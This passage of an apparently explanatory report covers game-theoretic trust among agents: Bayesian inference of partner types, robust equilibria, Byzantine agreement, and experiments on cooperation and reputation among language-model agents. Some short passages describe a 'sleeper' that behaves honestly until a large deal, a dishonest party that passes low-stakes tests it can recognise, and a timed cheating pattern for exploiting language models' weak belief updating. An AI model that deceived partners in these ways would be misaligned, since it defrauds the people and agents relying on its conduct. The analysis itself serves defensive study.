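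*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) turns this idea into an algorithm, Harsanyi–Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. It combines Harsanyi's beliefs about types with Richard Bellman's equation for planning over many steps. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a set of candidate types and a prior probability for each.
2. After each action by its partner, it multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that this type would have acted that way. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, as Bayes' rule requires.
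3. For each action it could take itself, it calculates its expected payoff over future rounds, weighting the types' predicted responses by their current probabilities.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose a buyer in the purchase game considers three types of seller. A reliable seller delivers 90% of the time, a careless one 50% and a cheat 10%. The buyer's prior probabilities for these types are 60%, 30% and 10%. The seller then fails to deliver. Multiplying each prior by that type's chance of not delivering gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each product by 0.30 gives the new probabilities, which are 20% for reliable, 50% for careless and 30% for a cheat.

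| | Prior | After one failure | After two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable (delivers 90%) | 60% | 20% | 4% |
| Careless (delivers 50%) | 30% | 50% | 46% |
| Cheat (delivers 10%) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that the next delivery arrives | 70% | 46% | 31% |

A buyer that pays first gets 3 if the seller delivers and 0 if not, while a buyer that keeps the fee gets 1. The buyer should therefore pay if the chance of delivery is above one third. After one failure, the expected payoff from paying is 1.38, so the buyer still pays, but after two it falls to 0.94, so the buyer keeps the fee.

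But a buyer that plans one deal ahead may pay a third time. It loses about 0.06 on average by doing so. If the seller does deliver, the chance of another delivery rises to 48%, and the next deal is worth 1.44 instead of 1. Taking into account the chance that the seller doesn't deliver, the average benefit is 0.14, so the experiment is worthwhile if the buyer's discount factor is above about 0.4. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents an algorithm that needs no separate rule for such experiments, because its planning step already includes what each action could reveal. However, looking far ahead takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible futures grows exponentially.

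The agent's predictions eventually become as accurate as one likes if the partner's type never changes, is in the candidate set and has a positive prior probability. Albrecht and colleagues derive this from a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In simulations with ten candidate types, the algorithm often identified the true one within three to five rounds. The choice of prior still affected payoffs long afterwards, because it changed the agent's opening moves and the other player adapted to them.

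### When the true type is missing

In an example by Albrecht and colleagues, a partner alternates between two actions, L and R, but the agent considers only a type that always plays R and a type that repeats L, R, R. The partner's first move, L, rules out the first type, and its third move, also L, rules out the second. Both types now have probability zero, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. The same thing happens if the agent considers a type that always plays L and a type that always plays R, and the partner switches between them.

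A simple remedy is to assume that every type sometimes makes mistakes. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has each candidate type assign probability 1 − ε to its predicted action and divide the small remainder ε among all other actions. No type's probability can then reach zero. But if every candidate type is wrong, the agent may still become almost certain of the one that fits best.

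Suppose a seller delivers every small order and no large one, and a buyer places equal numbers of both. The three types in the table ignore order size, so the buyer soon becomes nearly certain that the seller is careless. The buyer's 50% forecast of delivery matches the average but is wrong for every order. It expects 1.5 per deal and keeps paying for both sizes, though it could average 2 by paying only for small orders.

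Researchers have proposed several other repairs:

- **Adding instead of multiplying.** An agent can add up the probabilities that a type gave to the observed actions. This can track a partner that changes type, but it may never settle on the truth. If a partner always plays A and the other candidate plays A half the time, Albrecht and colleagues show that the probability of the true type stays at two thirds.
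- **Watching for a switch.** *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes a method that uses a neural network to detect when a partner changes from one known type to another.
- **Adjustable types.** Albrecht and Stone (2019), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, let each type have unknown numerical parameters, such as a delivery rate, and estimate these during play.
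- **Testing the fit.** Albrecht and colleagues also give a statistical test of whether a candidate type could plausibly have produced the observed behaviour. An agent can use it to discover that its candidate types are wrong, though not what to put in their place.

Including the true type is even harder when both sides are learning, because each side's strategy depends on what it learns about the other. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in some repeated games, players cannot learn to predict each other while also responding optimally after every possible history. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) avoids this obstacle by requiring accurate predictions only for events that occur, and by excluding a class of games. The agents sample a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy from their current beliefs and respond to it. Kang proves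 that their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

This still requires that each agent's prior not rule out what the opponent actually does (the "grain of truth" condition). Kang's simulations support the theory, but they paired copies of one language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, whose prior probably covers its own strategies. The condition is harder to meet when the opponent is a stranger with a hidden goal. Convergence to an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two agents that always defect are in equilibrium.

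### Bad types that wait

Adding the right type to the set does not help while that type behaves exactly like an honest one. Suppose a seller is honest with probability 99%, and otherwise a "sleeper" that delivers every small order and cheats on the first large one. Both types always deliver small orders, so these deliveries don't change the probability of either type, and after 1,000 of them the probability of a sleeper is still 1%.

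The buyer should therefore accept a large deal only if the possible loss is less than 99 times the possible gain. No number of small deals can change that limit. A buyer that considered only the three types in the table, and left out sleepers, would be more than 99.99% certain after twenty deliveries that the seller is reliable, and would expect a 90% chance of delivery however large the order.

Albrecht and colleagues give a related example in which the agent's own good behaviour hides its partner's type. The partner cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, the partner starts defecting forever with a probability of 10% or 50%, depending on its type. While the agent cooperates, it predicts its partner's actions perfectly but learns nothing about its type. If the agent defects once and the partner retaliates, the probability the agent assigns to the less forgiving type rises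 from 50% to 83%, but the partner will never cooperate again.

A partner's cooperation is evidence that it is trustworthy only if an untrustworthy partner would have defected in the same situation. Low-stakes tests can help if an untrustworthy partner mistakes them for a real opportunity to gain by defecting. A dishonest seller that can tell a test order from a valuable one will fill the test order honestly.

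### Inference with language models

Language models can supply a large and flexible set of candidate types, which the older methods lacked. In Jha and colleagues' system, ROTE, a language model takes a record of an agent's behaviour and writes many short Python programs that might explain it. Ordinary code then weighs the programs by Bayes' rule. ROTE predicted the actions of simulated agents up to 50% more accurately than competing methods, and it predicted human players' actions about as well as other people did.

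In *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025), the language model itself classifies the partner. The model receives a short summary of the partner's behaviour in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and matches the partner to a type from a list. It adapted more reliably when it was shown examples of earlier behaviour.

Identifying a partner's type is useful only if the agent acts on it in time. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents often continued with an outdated plan after correctly identifying what their partner was doing. The paper's agent therefore checks how likely each new action is under its current belief before updating that belief. If the agent was confident and the action was very unlikely, it drops its plan and makes a new one. Simpler rules could earn similar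 rewards, but they replanned more than 100 times per game, about a hundred times as often as this agent.

The partners in these tests had no reason to hide their type. Other experiments suggest that language models could be easy to deceive if they inferred a partner's type unaided. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters play against opponents of two possible types, and trained simple classifiers to read the opponent's type from each model's internal activity. When the prompt stated how each type behaves, the classifiers were right more than 75% of the time for the larger models. In the harder case of an unknown goal, where the types differed only in their payoffs and the model had to work out how each would behave, accuracy sometimes fell almost to chance.

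The models also became worse at revising their beliefs. By round 10, their internal updates matched Bayes' rule less than half as well as they had at the start, and the updates had become too small. The opponent's first and latest actions were the easiest to recover from the models' internal activity. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could exploit this by cooperating at first, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end.

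Larger models have some of the same difficulties. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 in a repeated game of hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs they could calculate exactly. When they told the model what its opponent believed, the share of its 54 decisions that matched the best action rose from 67% to 96%. But when it had to infer those beliefs from the history, its estimates had about twice the squared error of always answering 50%. Hide-and-seek is a game of pure conflict and the samples were small, so the figures may not carry over to trade. The results still support the division of labour in ROTE, where the language model proposes types and ordinary code updates their probabilities.

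### Resilience and immunity

An agent that cannot list the possible types of other agents can instead look for a strategy that works against all of them. Nash equilibrium offers little such protection, because it covers only a single player who deviates for its own benefit. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) presents two further definitions that cover groups of deviators and the harm they do to others. Joseph Halpern developed these definitions with Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev and Rica Gonen.

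A strategy profile is **k-resilient** if no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1. A profile is **t-immune** if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off, whatever the group does. In symbols, for every group T of at most t players, every way τ in which they might play, and every player i outside T,

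uᵢ(σ₋T, τT) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

Here σ is the agreed profile, and the left side is player i's payoff when the group T plays τ and everyone else follows σ. Resilience concerns the payoffs of the players who deviate, while immunity concerns the payoffs of everyone else.

A **(k,t)-robust** equilibrium is t-immune, and no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating even if t others help it. The number t covers faulty and malicious agents, but Abraham, Dolev and Halpern prefer to think of these as rational players whose utilities nobody else knows (*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, 2018).

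Halpern illustrates the difference with a group of agents at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition can gain by leaving, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game, so staying is k-resilient for every k. But staying is not even 1-immune, because a single agent that leaves, for whatever reason, reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

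If everyone leaves, each agent gets 1, and no other agent can reduce that. No coalition can improve on it unless it includes every agent. So this game has a robust equilibrium, but it gives each agent half as much as the fragile one.

### Why robust equilibria are rare

Halpern notes that a robust equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist for any k and t other than the Nash case (1,0). Immunity is usually the harder condition to meet, because it requires that nobody's payoff depend on the cooperation of any t others, and most cooperation involves such dependence.

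In the purchase game, two agents that play grim trigger each earn 3 per round. If one defects from the start, the other gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worse than 3 per round at any discount factor. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the agents are patient enough, but no amount of patience makes it immune to a partner's defection. Mutual defection is immune because a partner that deviates from it can only raise the other agent's payoff.

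Some designs avoid the problem by paying honest agents more when others misbehave. *Gamu Blue* (Taweel, Yıldız and Küpçü, 2024) presents a software tool that checks games for these properties. In one of its examples, a client gives the same computation to several contractors and pays each of them if their answers agree. If the answers differ, honest contractors help identify the wrong ones and receive a bounty funded by the contractors who shirked.

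Suppose there are three contractors, the reward is 20, honest work costs 10, and a shortcut costs 5 but gives the right answer only half the time. If all three are honest, they earn 10 each. If one takes the shortcut, it loses 16.25 on average and the other two earn 20 each. If two take it, they lose 1.25 each and the third earns 20. Honest work is therefore each contractor's best choice whatever the others do, and an honest contractor never earns less because others take the shortcut.

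The arrangement does not prevent collusion. If all three take the same shortcut, their answers agree, they earn 15 each, and the client may get a wrong result. The arrangement also requires that the client can collect fines from shirkers, which would probably require deposits in an open market. For larger groups, even checking whether a given profile is robust becomes slow, because the exhaustive check by Taweel and colleagues takes time that grows exponentially with the number of players.

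### Replacing a trusted mediator

Robust equilibria are easier to find when the players can consult a mediator, a third party that everyone trusts. Suppose one of ten agents reports that a seller is a cheat, and all ten want to act on the report together. The trustworthy agents should all reach the same verdict, and if the reporter is trustworthy, that verdict should match its report. Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement and usually describe it with a general and soldiers, some of whom are traitors. A mediator makes the problem trivial, because the reporter can tell the mediator, which then tells everyone else.

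Without a mediator, the agents have to talk among themselves. Suppose there are three, a reporter and two listeners. The reporter tells one listener that the seller is a cheat and tells the other that it is honest. When the listeners compare what they heard, neither can tell whether the reporter gave them different reports or the other listener is lying. In general, agents that can only exchange private messages can reach agreement if fewer than a third of them are faulty.

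Abraham and colleagues extend this result from agreement to any robust equilibrium that a mediator makes possible. If the number of agents n is greater than 3k + 3t, cheap talk can always replace the mediator. The agents do not need to know one another's utilities, and the conversation ends within a fixed number of rounds.

For ten agents, k + t can then be at most 3. The group can withstand, for example, one selfish deviator and two agents with unknown goals, since 3 + 6 is less than 10. With nine agents, the guarantee no longer holds for this mixture. The table shows the largest t that ten agents can tolerate under different assumptions.

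| What the agents can rely on | Condition | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | n > 3k + 3t | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Known utilities and a punishment strategy | n > 2k + 3t | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Broadcast messages | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | n > k + t | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Private messages with unpredictable delays | n > 4k + 4t | 1 | 0 | none |

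A punishment strategy is a threat that leaves every player worse off than in the equilibrium, even if k + t players refuse to take part. Only the rational players' utilities must be known. A broadcast message reaches everyone in identical form, so a reporter cannot tell two listeners different things. The results for broadcast and cryptography are approximate, meaning a deviator might still gain a very small amount.

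*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) gives the condition for delayed messages. Messages between agents on the internet are often delayed, and an agent that has heard nothing from another cannot tell whether the other is slow or has stopped. The requirement falls back to n > 3k + 3t if the agents accept a small probability of error.

A public-key infrastructure, which reliably links each agent to a key for signing messages, helps far more than anything else in the table. In the example with three agents, the listeners could prove that the reporter had lied by showing each other its two signed statements. But the agents must then trust whoever issues the keys. Abraham and colleagues accept that this moves the need for trust elsewhere, though they think users may trust such an infrastructure more than a mediator.

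If one of these conditions fails, then under the same assumptions there is at least one game in which talk cannot replace the mediator, though it may still do so in others. The conditions depend on the number of agents, not the number of owners, so an operator that secretly runs four of the ten agents breaks the condition for private messages, whether or not the others know its goals, because 3 × 4 is more than 10. If all ten run the same flawed model, t could be ten. Shared flaws made cooperation easier to sustain in the anonymous populations above, but here they can remove the guarantee entirely.

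The mediator in these theorems only passes messages, so in a single purchase each side still does best by withholding, whatever the mediator recommends. Agreement also does not make a report true, since ten agents may agree on a false verdict if the reporter is malicious. An escrow service is a stronger third party than the mediator because it controls the fee.

### Byzantine, altruistic and rational agents

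In 2005, distributed-systems researchers proposed the Byzantine–altruistic–rational (BAR) model for services run jointly by many independent owners. Besides faulty (Byzantine) and selfish (rational) participants, the model includes altruistic ones, which follow the protocol even when doing so is against their interests. The aim is to design a protocol that rational participants want to follow and that still works for everyone except the Byzantine participants.

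The BAR model limits the number of Byzantine participants but allows any number of rational ones. It usually treats participants that collude as Byzantine, whereas (k,t)-robustness counts selfish coalitions separately. Immunity is also stricter about payoffs. For example, a backup service might keep everyone's files safe despite a few Byzantine members while the others do extra work to compensate. A BAR designer would accept this arrangement, but it would not be immune because the extra work lowers payoffs.

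An altruistic participant is what this report calls a good commitment type. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) gives a real example from the file-sharing network Gnutella, where nearly 70% of users shared nothing and the top 1% of sharing hosts provided almost half of all responses. A system that depends on so few volunteers stops working well when they leave. A protocol that rational participants also want to follow avoids this dependence.

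Halpern also explains why computer scientists often avoid assigning goals or probabilities to malicious agents. One attacker may only want to delay a decision, while another may want to cause disagreement, so any choice of payoffs would be hard to justify.

### The cost when most agents are benign

Inference does little harm to honest agents as long as the candidate types are adequate. In 1 case out of 100, a reliable seller from the table above fails in both of its first two deals. A buyer that does not plan ahead then stops paying, and because it sees no further deliveries, it never discovers its mistake. The precaution against sleepers does more harm to honest agents. A buyer that takes seriously a 1% chance that a seller is a sleeper must refuse every deal whose possible loss is more than 99 times its gain, although 99 of every 100 sellers it turns away are honest.

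A worst-case guarantee requires the same precautions however few bad agents there are. The client with three contractors pays 60 for a result that one honest contractor would have supplied for 20. In the bargaining example, agents that play safe get 1 each even if all of them would have stayed.

Whether that is too cautious depends on the size of the group. Suppose each agent independently leaves the table with probability 1%. In a group of ten, if one agent stays, all nine others also stay 91% of the time. Staying therefore averages 1.83, and an agent that takes the guaranteed payoff instead gives up nearly half of that. In a group of 100, staying averages only 0.74, so the safe choice is better. The safe choice becomes the better one when the group reaches 70 agents.

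A buyer can also combine the two approaches by limiting its stakes. Suppose that, compared with not trading, the buyer gains 2s from an honest deal of size s and loses s if the seller cheats. The buyer starts with a deal of size 1, triples the size after each delivery and stops at the first failure. Whenever the seller cheats, the buyer's earlier gains cover all but 1 of its loss. For example, if the seller cheats on the fourth deal, the buyer loses 27 after gaining 26 from deals of size 1, 3 and 9.

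This works against sleepers, Byzantine sellers and types that nobody has thought of, though a cheat that returns under a new name can take the 1 again. It also slows down trade with honest sellers, because a buyer that wants a deal of size 1,000 must first complete seven smaller ones.

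## Experiments on whether reputation makes language-model agents cooperate

Economists tested reputation theory on people long before anyone could test it on language models. In 1988, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt published an experiment in which one borrower met a series of lenders over eight rounds. With a probability of one in three, the borrower's payoffs made repayment the better choice. Otherwise, the borrower earned more by keeping the money. Lenders knew these odds but not which kind of borrower they faced. Borrowers who gained by keeping the money still tended to repay in early rounds and default near the end, much as the theory of Kreps and colleagues predicts. The theory fitted better if lenders assigned an extra probability of about 17% to repayment out of honesty, a belief they apparently held before the experiment.

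In 1993, James Andreoni and John Miller had subjects play twenty prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each, with some chance that each new partner was a computer playing tit for tat. Subjects who knew the chance was 50% cooperated more than those for whom it was 1 in 1,000.

Researchers first have to establish whether a language model that sees a stranger's record cooperates more than one that does not.

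### Cooperation without any record

Reputation can increase cooperation only if agents would otherwise defect, and some earlier models rarely did. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four models with versions that reason at length before they answer. Each version played a one-off prisoner's dilemma 100 times.

| Developer and models | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
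|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95% | 16% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same with extended thinking) | 100% | 96% |

The effect is large for two developers' models and small for the other two. DeepSeek's model hardly cooperated to begin with, and Anthropic's hardly changed. Each developer's two versions may also differ in more than their reasoning. But Li and Shirado got a similar result within one model by making GPT-4o work through its decision in steps. In a one-off public goods game, where agents contribute to a pool that is doubled and split equally, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when it reasoned in fifteen steps.

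Reasoning models also affected the other agents in their group. In ten-round games, groups of four GPT-4o agents kept cooperating, while groups of four o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time. Groups with two of each started at about 58% cooperation and ended below 50%. Within a mixed group, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. The o1 agents cooperated more when they played with GPT-4o agents than when they played only with each other.

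Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found free-riding in a public goods game. Seven copies of one model each received 20 tokens per round for fifteen rounds. They first chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option, then decided how much to contribute. Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier experiment of the same design. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions.

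The reasoning model o3-mini behaved differently on its medium setting, giving about 11 tokens and never free-riding. The results for two other reasoning models come from a single run each. None of the agents could build a personal reputation, because the experimenters scrambled their identities every round. People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the reverse.

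*CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, has since shown that models without extended reasoning can defect as consistently as models with it. It tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. In one-off games, all except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, far less than in Li and Shirado's experiment.

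Differences in the instructions may explain much of this. Tewolde and colleagues tell each agent to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues state no goal. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested different instructions on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In its game, six agents start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a stated probability that they lose what they kept.

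When that probability is zero, paying in can only cost an agent money, yet four of the five models paid in. Most paid less once the prompt stated that only their own cash mattered. Every model contributed at least once even when its scripted partners never did, which put the target out of reach. Several models could identify the more profitable strategy when asked, but their contributions barely changed with the risk. A high rate of cooperation may therefore be a habit. Reputation works through incentives, so it may have little influence on an agent that ignores them.

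### How much each mechanism recovered

CoopEval's four games are all versions of the same conflict. Two are the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each wants to undercut the other until both name 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a trustee, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if the investor invests and the trustee shares, and 4 if neither does. If the investor invests and the trustee keeps everything, the trustee gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

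Tewolde and colleagues add one of five mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition.** An agent keeps the same partners and sees what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation with a shorter record.** Partners change every round, and an agent sees the outcomes of its new partners' last three rounds.
- **Reputation with a fuller record.** The agent also sees what those partners' earlier partners had done before, and so on back through the three rounds.
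- **Mediation.** An agent may let a third party choose its action.
- **Contracts.** Agents may agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the one-off game, mediation and contracts can support it in an equilibrium with credible threats. Repetition and the fuller record can too if the game is likely enough to continue, though the proof for the fuller record requires an unlimited history. For the shorter record, and for histories cut off after a few rounds as in the experiments, they prove only that a Nash equilibrium can support the outcome, and its threats may not be credible. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

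Tewolde and colleagues tell the agents that each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, but they actually run fifteen rounds and give later ones less weight. They test the models in every combination except under reputation, where partners must vary, and repeat each test three times. The next table shows the average share of the gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games come from rescaling the reported payoffs.

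| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, shorter record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

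Reputation helped on average, but its effect varied widely between games. The shorter record recovered two thirds of the gain in the trust game and almost none of it in the traveller's dilemma. Patience cannot explain this, because the models did worst in the game where cooperation is easiest to sustain in theory. By the grim-trigger formula, cooperation needs a continuation probability of only 25% in the traveller's dilemma, compared with 50% in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 63% in the trust game, where the models did best.

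The trust game is also the one most like a purchase from a stranger, because only the trustee can gain by cheating a cooperative partner. In Ali and Miller's theory, too, cooperation is easier to sustain when only one side is tempted to cheat. For an agent that pays before delivery, the trust game's 67% may therefore be a better guide than the average of 32%.

CoopEval does not test how well cooperation survives bad types, because none of its agents is required to defect regardless of what happens. An agent that defects under these instructions is trying to earn points, so a mechanism that changes which actions earn the most points can change its behaviour. The percentages also describe only one generation of models, and the developers have since released newer ones.

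### Why changing partners hurt cooperation

Many agents defected before they had any record of their partners to judge. In the first round under reputation, all models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode in the public goods game and undercut their partners in the traveller's dilemma 50–100% of the time. Later partners could see these defections, and models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. In Fudenberg and Wolitzky's theory of noisy deals, failures spread through a community in a similar way.

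A good record, however, did surprisingly little to encourage cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Agents lack a history only in the first round, so the result may partly reflect a decline in cooperation over time. Even so, it is a poor sign for a mechanism meant to reward good conduct.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they had trouble predicting what strangers would do. GPT-5.2 sorted the explanations into fifteen kinds of argument. Under reputation, the explanations for 58% of decisions mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, an unusually high share. Arguments about returning a favour or punishing a defection appeared occasionally under repetition but not under reputation. A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice, but here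 they fit the models' behaviour, which was as if a partner's conduct towards others revealed little about how it would treat them.

### Does a fuller record help?

The fuller record did worse than the shorter one in all four games, though the trust game accounts for most of the difference in the average. CoopEval's own theorem relies on the extra detail, but Clark and colleagues' theory does not require it, because the shorter record already shows what both sides did in each round.

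A likely explanation is that models handle long histories badly. The fuller record is a nested list that shows, under each past encounter, the earlier encounters of the agents involved, and a model has to work out from it who deserves punishment. Tewolde and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility, citing *The Memory Curse* (2026), which links longer recall in language-model agents to weaker cooperation.

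They then varied the settings in the prisoner's dilemma, with less tidy results:

| Rounds shown | Chance of another round | Shorter record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 80% | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 80% | 42% | 41% |
| 3 | 70% | 54% | 47% |
| 3 | 90% | 32% | 41% |

Showing two rounds worked better than showing three, but showing four worked at least as well as showing three. With two rounds, the fuller record worked better than the shorter one. Each setting was repeated only three times, so differences of a few points may be noise.

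The effect of the continuation probability is even more surprising, because a longer future should encourage cooperation. The scoring may explain part of the effect, since a higher probability gives later rounds more weight. If cooperation declines during a game, this lowers the average even when the agents behave the same way.

An older experiment found that agents cooperated more when they saw more of each other's history. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve copies of one model play a donor game for twelve rounds. In each round, half the agents decided how much of their resources to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a gift could be rewarded only by other agents, through indirect reciprocity. A donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given when it was last a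 donor, what share the agent who received that gift had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

After each game, the six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own. Over ten generations, average resources rose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-4o. When the record covered one step instead of three, Claude's gains were smaller and Gemini's disappeared.

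The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results disagree. CoopEval's fuller record branches, whereas Vallinder and Hughes's is a single short chain. Vallinder and Hughes also had their agents write a strategy in advance that specified how to use the record. One late Claude strategy gave 76% of the weight to the recipient's last gift, 19% to the gift before it in the chain and 5% to the earliest. A detailed record may help an agent that has a rule for reading it but confuse one that must reinterpret it every round.

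Cooperation in the donor game also depends on how generous the first generation is. Claude reached high cooperation in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Letting agents spend resources to reduce a recipient's resources helped Claude, which almost never did so, and hurt Gemini, which did so in 14% of encounters.

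Rising gifts also do not prove that reputation caused the increase. Claude may become more generous whenever it rewrites a strategy, whether or not it gains from being generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to rule it out.

### When agents can choose their partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect of reputation. In its system, RepuNet, agents write a short assessment of each partner and score it from −1 to 1. They also assess their own standing, gossip about others, and decide whom they are willing to meet again. For the prisoner's dilemma, Ren and colleagues gave ten of the twenty agents self-interested personalities and the other ten altruistic ones. The agents ran on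 GPT-4o mini.

They also tested the system in a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game. The table shows average rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment in the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
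| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation without the system fell to 9%, even though half the agents were instructed to be altruistic. With the system, most of the self-interested agents must have cooperated too, since only half the agents were altruistic. The result also held for two other models. Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated 95% of the time with the system, but without it Qwen3 Plus cooperated 10% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25%.

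This seems to conflict with CoopEval, where the shorter record recovered 41% of the gain in the prisoner's dilemma. A plausible reason is that RepuNet's agents can drop a partner, much like the agents in Clark and colleagues' theory that can refuse a deal. Ren and colleagues saw cooperative agents form dense clusters and cut off those with poor reputations. The payoffs are unlikely to be the reason, because grim trigger needs a continuation probability of 50% in both versions of the game.

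RepuNet also prompts its agents to judge each partner, consider their own reputation and then decide whether to keep the connection, while CoopEval's agents only receive a history. Ren and colleagues did not test partner choice separately from these prompts, so either could explain much of the effect.

Gossip added only two to four percentage points. Agents in a group of twenty can learn a lot from their own encounters, so we can infer little from this about gossip in the large markets that Sugaya and Wolitzky study. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive, which makes it a weak test of whether agents can use warnings or resist slander. A self-interested personality is only an instruction to pursue one's own benefit, and an agent can follow it by cooperating once cooperation is in its interest.

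### Mediators and contracts

CoopEval's most effective mechanisms do not require agents to judge a stranger's past. CoopEval's mediator acts on behalf of agents that delegate to it, whereas the mediator in Abraham and colleagues' theory only passes messages. Each agent proposes a plan for the mediator, and the agents vote on the proposals. They all know the winning plan before they decide whether to delegate.

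In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan for the mediator is to cooperate if both agents delegate to it and to defect if only one does. CoopEval's payoffs are 3 for a lone defector, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. If the partner delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. If the partner acts alone, the mediator defects on the agent's behalf, which is the best reply whether the partner cooperates or defects. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, so an agent can choose it without judging its partner's type.

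A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both agents agree that a defector pays its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, while a cooperator that meets a defector gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating therefore earns 1 more than defecting, whatever the partner does. In CoopEval, a contract takes effect only if every player accepts it.

The models could often design such arrangements. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, only Claude exceeded 67%. Because the agents vote, one good proposal is often enough for the whole group. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often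 failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available.

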